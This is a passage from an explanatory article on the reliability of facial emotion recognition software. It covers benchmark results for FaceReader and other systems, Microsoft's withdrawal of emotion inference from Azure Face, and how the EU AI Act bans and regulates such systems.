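On the posed videos, the two best programs came close to the human observers. Most programs did worse on the elicited videos, though still better than chance. Their average scores may understate how hard the elicited videos were for them, because the two sets contain different mixes of emotions. The elicited set has 196 videos labelled happiness and only three labelled anger, so a program that always answered "happiness" would score about 42 percent. It would score 17 percent on the posed set, where the six emotions are almost equally common.

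Neither set of videos has a verified record of what people felt. The correct answer for a posed video was the emotion the person had tried to show. For an elicited video, it was the unvalidated judgment of the researchers who built the database. In Dublin City University's *New Artificial Intelligence research from Dr Damien Dupré*, Dupré warns companies that the programs measure only how well a face matches the expression that is supposed to go with an emotion. The human score of 72.5 percent has the same limit.

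Subtle expressions may be a particular problem for software. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier test of CERT, Facet's predecessor. CERT correctly labelled 89 percent of intense, typical expressions but only 21 percent of subtle ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 percent.

People do not always beat software. *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* compared human observers with one program on videos from a wider range of databases. The program did better than people on posed faces with typical patterns, and about as well on spontaneous ones. The human advantage in the eight-product test may therefore depend partly on which videos and programs the researchers chose.

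The posed and elicited videos also show different people, which could explain some of the difference between them. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* avoids this problem by using both kinds of expression from the same people. Across three studies, 2,408 observers judged 1,244 expressions and still perceived emotions differently in posed and spontaneous ones. Good results on posed faces therefore do not reliably predict how a product will perform on its users.

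### A 2026 test of FaceReader

In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested version 10 of FaceReader, five networks built for facial expressions and five small vision-language models on four datasets.

| Dataset | Material | FaceReader 10 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed photographs | 98.7% | 90.9% |
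| WSEFEP | Posed photographs | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| RAVDESS | Videos of actors speaking | 36.8% | 60.5% |
| CREMA-D | Videos of actors speaking | 14.9% | 48.7% |

The results for photographs largely reproduce the developer's own figures of 98.7 and 97.2 percent. But these pictures are very easy to classify, because WSEFEP shows 30 people chosen from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience, and includes only the photographs that judges found most intense and unambiguous.

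The videos contain weaker expressions, and the actors are talking. Gratch points out that in a single frame, a mouth saying "cheese" looks the same as a smiling one. Human observers largely ignore such movements, but many programs do not.

FaceReader's score on CREMA-D is slightly below the 16.7 percent expected from random guessing among the dataset's six emotions. This may understate the program's normal performance. The researchers joined all the clips into one long file, then matched FaceReader's output to each clip by time. FaceReader's F1 score for happiness was 27 percent, while every other system scored between 62 and 81 percent, so a matching error could have contributed to the low score.

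The RAVDESS result is more believable because FaceReader still recognised happiness well there, with an F1 score of 84 percent. It also fits an earlier test that Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite, in which version 8 scored up to 97 percent on standard posed photographs and 31 percent on images from uncontrolled settings.

All four datasets use acted emotions. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) instead compared the labels from a conversational agent's facial module with what users said they felt. Users mostly reported happiness (14 times), calmness (9) or attention (8), but the module labelled 25 of the 40 recorded expressions as disgust or anger. It classified five of the eight attentive users as disgusted.

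These numbers are small, but the error is plausible, since people often lower their brows when they concentrate. A school or employer using such a system could mistake attention for hostility.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion recognition from Azure Face, a service that analyses pictures of faces for other companies' software. Microsoft (2022) said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences about emotion did not generalise well across uses, regions and demographic groups, and that the technology heightened privacy concerns. The company had consulted outside experts but did not name them. Barrett had visited Microsoft in February 2020.

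The difficulty of generalising is especially serious for a general-purpose service, because a company that sells open access cannot know whether customers will use the program at a wedding or in a clinic. In a separate post, Microsoft's Azure team also mentioned the risk that customers would use such labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

The feature closed to new customers on the day of the announcement, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft also stopped offering estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It kept the functions that locate a face and its landmarks, estimate head position, and detect glasses, blur, poor exposure and covered areas.

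Microsoft's removal of smile detection is surprising, because a smile is a visible movement that a human coder can check. The company grouped smiles with gender and age as attributes open to misuse and gave no separate reason for removing smile detection.

The company continued to use the retired functions in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. This use has an advantage over an automatic decision because someone who learns that a friend is smiling knows what the two of them were just talking about and can judge what the smile means.

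Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that Microsoft withdrew emotion inference only from Azure Face and objected specifically to "open-ended" access. For other systems that infer emotions, the company promised only careful analysis.

### The European ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further in workplaces and educational institutions. It prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

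The lawmakers gave their reasons in the European Commission's *Recital 44*, an introductory passage that explains part of the law. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings. The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had judged the evidence on faces by similar criteria. The recital adds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, who may be treated unfairly as a result.

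The scientific objection applies wherever the technology is used, but the ban covers only settings where the imbalance of power is a particular concern. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives examples from the Commission's guidelines. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but using voice recognition to track customers' emotions falls outside the ban. The ban also covers recruitment and admission tests, but not an online language course.

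The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that infers emotion from written text is exempt. Interpretations differ on whether the ban also covers inferring someone's intentions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* suggests that it seems not to, because the relevant article of the Act mentions only emotions. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines include intentions in the ban.

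Under another recital, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, detecting a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion. A camera that takes a picture when people smile is therefore outside the definition. An employer who counted smiles to estimate staff morale would probably be breaking the law, even if the software itself never named an emotion.

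The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but programs do not necessarily recognise these more reliably. A pain detector can give a laughing face a high pain score, and an employer or hospital that acted on that score would make the same kind of mistake as one that relied on a false label of anger.

### Duties for permitted systems

Emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban are "high-risk" and must meet additional requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists biometric systems among those affected, and mandatory risk management among the postponed duties.

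The amendment did not postpone the duty to inform people. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the organisation must tell them no later than their first exposure.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the notice need not explain the system's purpose. A shop could apparently comply with a sign telling customers that emotion recognition is in use, but not which emotions the system infers or how often it is wrong. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, also requires organisations to follow data protection law. It exempts systems from the notice requirement if the law permits their use for detecting,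 preventing or investigating crimes, provided there are safeguards.

The workplace and education ban would not cover some of the most consequential uses of emotion recognition, such as screening travellers. In 2019, Hungary, Latvia and Greece piloted a system that looked for signs of deception in travellers' faces.

National authorities have begun to explain the new duty. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives organisations guidance on how to inform people.

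### Judging audiences instead of individuals

Gratch opposes a general ban on affect recognition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called on regulators to prohibit its use in important decisions about people's lives. Gratch objected that a literal reading of this proposal would stop doctors from using validated questionnaires to identify patients at risk of mental illness. The EU's rules largely avoid this problem, because they cover only biometric data and their ban exempts medical uses.

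He argues that facial analysis can work when developers train a program in one context and use it in a similar one. In a large study that Affectiva supported, viewers' expressions predicted whether they liked an advertisement and, somewhat less well, whether they intended to buy the product. Besides facial expressions, the program used the type of product and the viewer's country, and it worked best for advertisements that were meant to be funny.

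Only 17 percent of the video frames contained an expression, so the program could not determine whether a particular person liked an advertisement. The predictions required a panel of people watching the same video.

A hypothetical example shows why a smile, or its absence, is not much use for judging one person, and why a panel helps. Suppose 20 percent of people who like a funny advertisement smile at it, as do 10 percent of those who dislike it. If half of all viewers like the advertisement, a smile raises the probability that a viewer likes it from 50 to 67 percent, and the absence of a smile lowers it to 47 percent.

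Now suppose a company shows two funny advertisements to 2,000 people each. If 70 percent like the first and 30 percent like the second, about 340 people will smile at the first and 260 at the second. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the company can tell which advertisement is more popular. But the comparison works only if the advertisements are similar, because a sad one could be popular without making anyone smile.

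Mistakes in market research also tend to do less harm. In the *Scientific American* article, the face researcher Aleix Martinez accepts that software might estimate a group's average response, and an error would probably make an advertisement only slightly less effective. An error in a job interview could keep someone from getting the job.

### Drowsiness and facial movement

Drowsiness detection is a narrower task than emotion recognition. A camera in a car records one person in a known position doing a known activity, and a developer can check its alarms against whether drivers fall asleep.

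Even so, a useful drowsiness detector has to measure how long and how often the eyes close, which takes more than a single frame. Manokara and colleagues found closed eyes in 80 percent of the clips in which people recalled a positive surprise. These people were awake and talking, so many of the closures were presumably blinks.

Other products could report facial movements and leave the interpretation to someone who knows the situation. They would not have to infer an emotion, but their measurements would still have to be accurate. Manokara and colleagues checked version 9 of FaceReader against one trained coder on 264 clips. The action units that passed included raised cheeks (AU6), tight eyelids (AU7), smiles (AU12), parted lips (AU25) and closed eyes (AU43). The brow, nose and lip movements that help to distinguish a grimace from a smile (AU4, AU9, AU10 and AU20) were not among those that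 passed. On this evidence, FaceReader is better at detecting the movements that smiles and grimaces share than the ones that distinguish them, although a second coder might have agreed with the program more often.

Gratch describes other sources of error. Changing only the lighting altered one program's score for a lowered brow, and tilting the head changed how much surprise programs detected. In one picture, a program misidentified the gap between a woman's fingers as her mouth. His group also found that a system for identifying disengaged workers misclassified Black participants more often than white ones.

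He recommends that researchers use windowless rooms with plain backgrounds, standardize the lighting and camera positions, and ask participants not to touch their faces. These conditions are possible in a laboratory but usually not in a shop, a classroom or a moving car.
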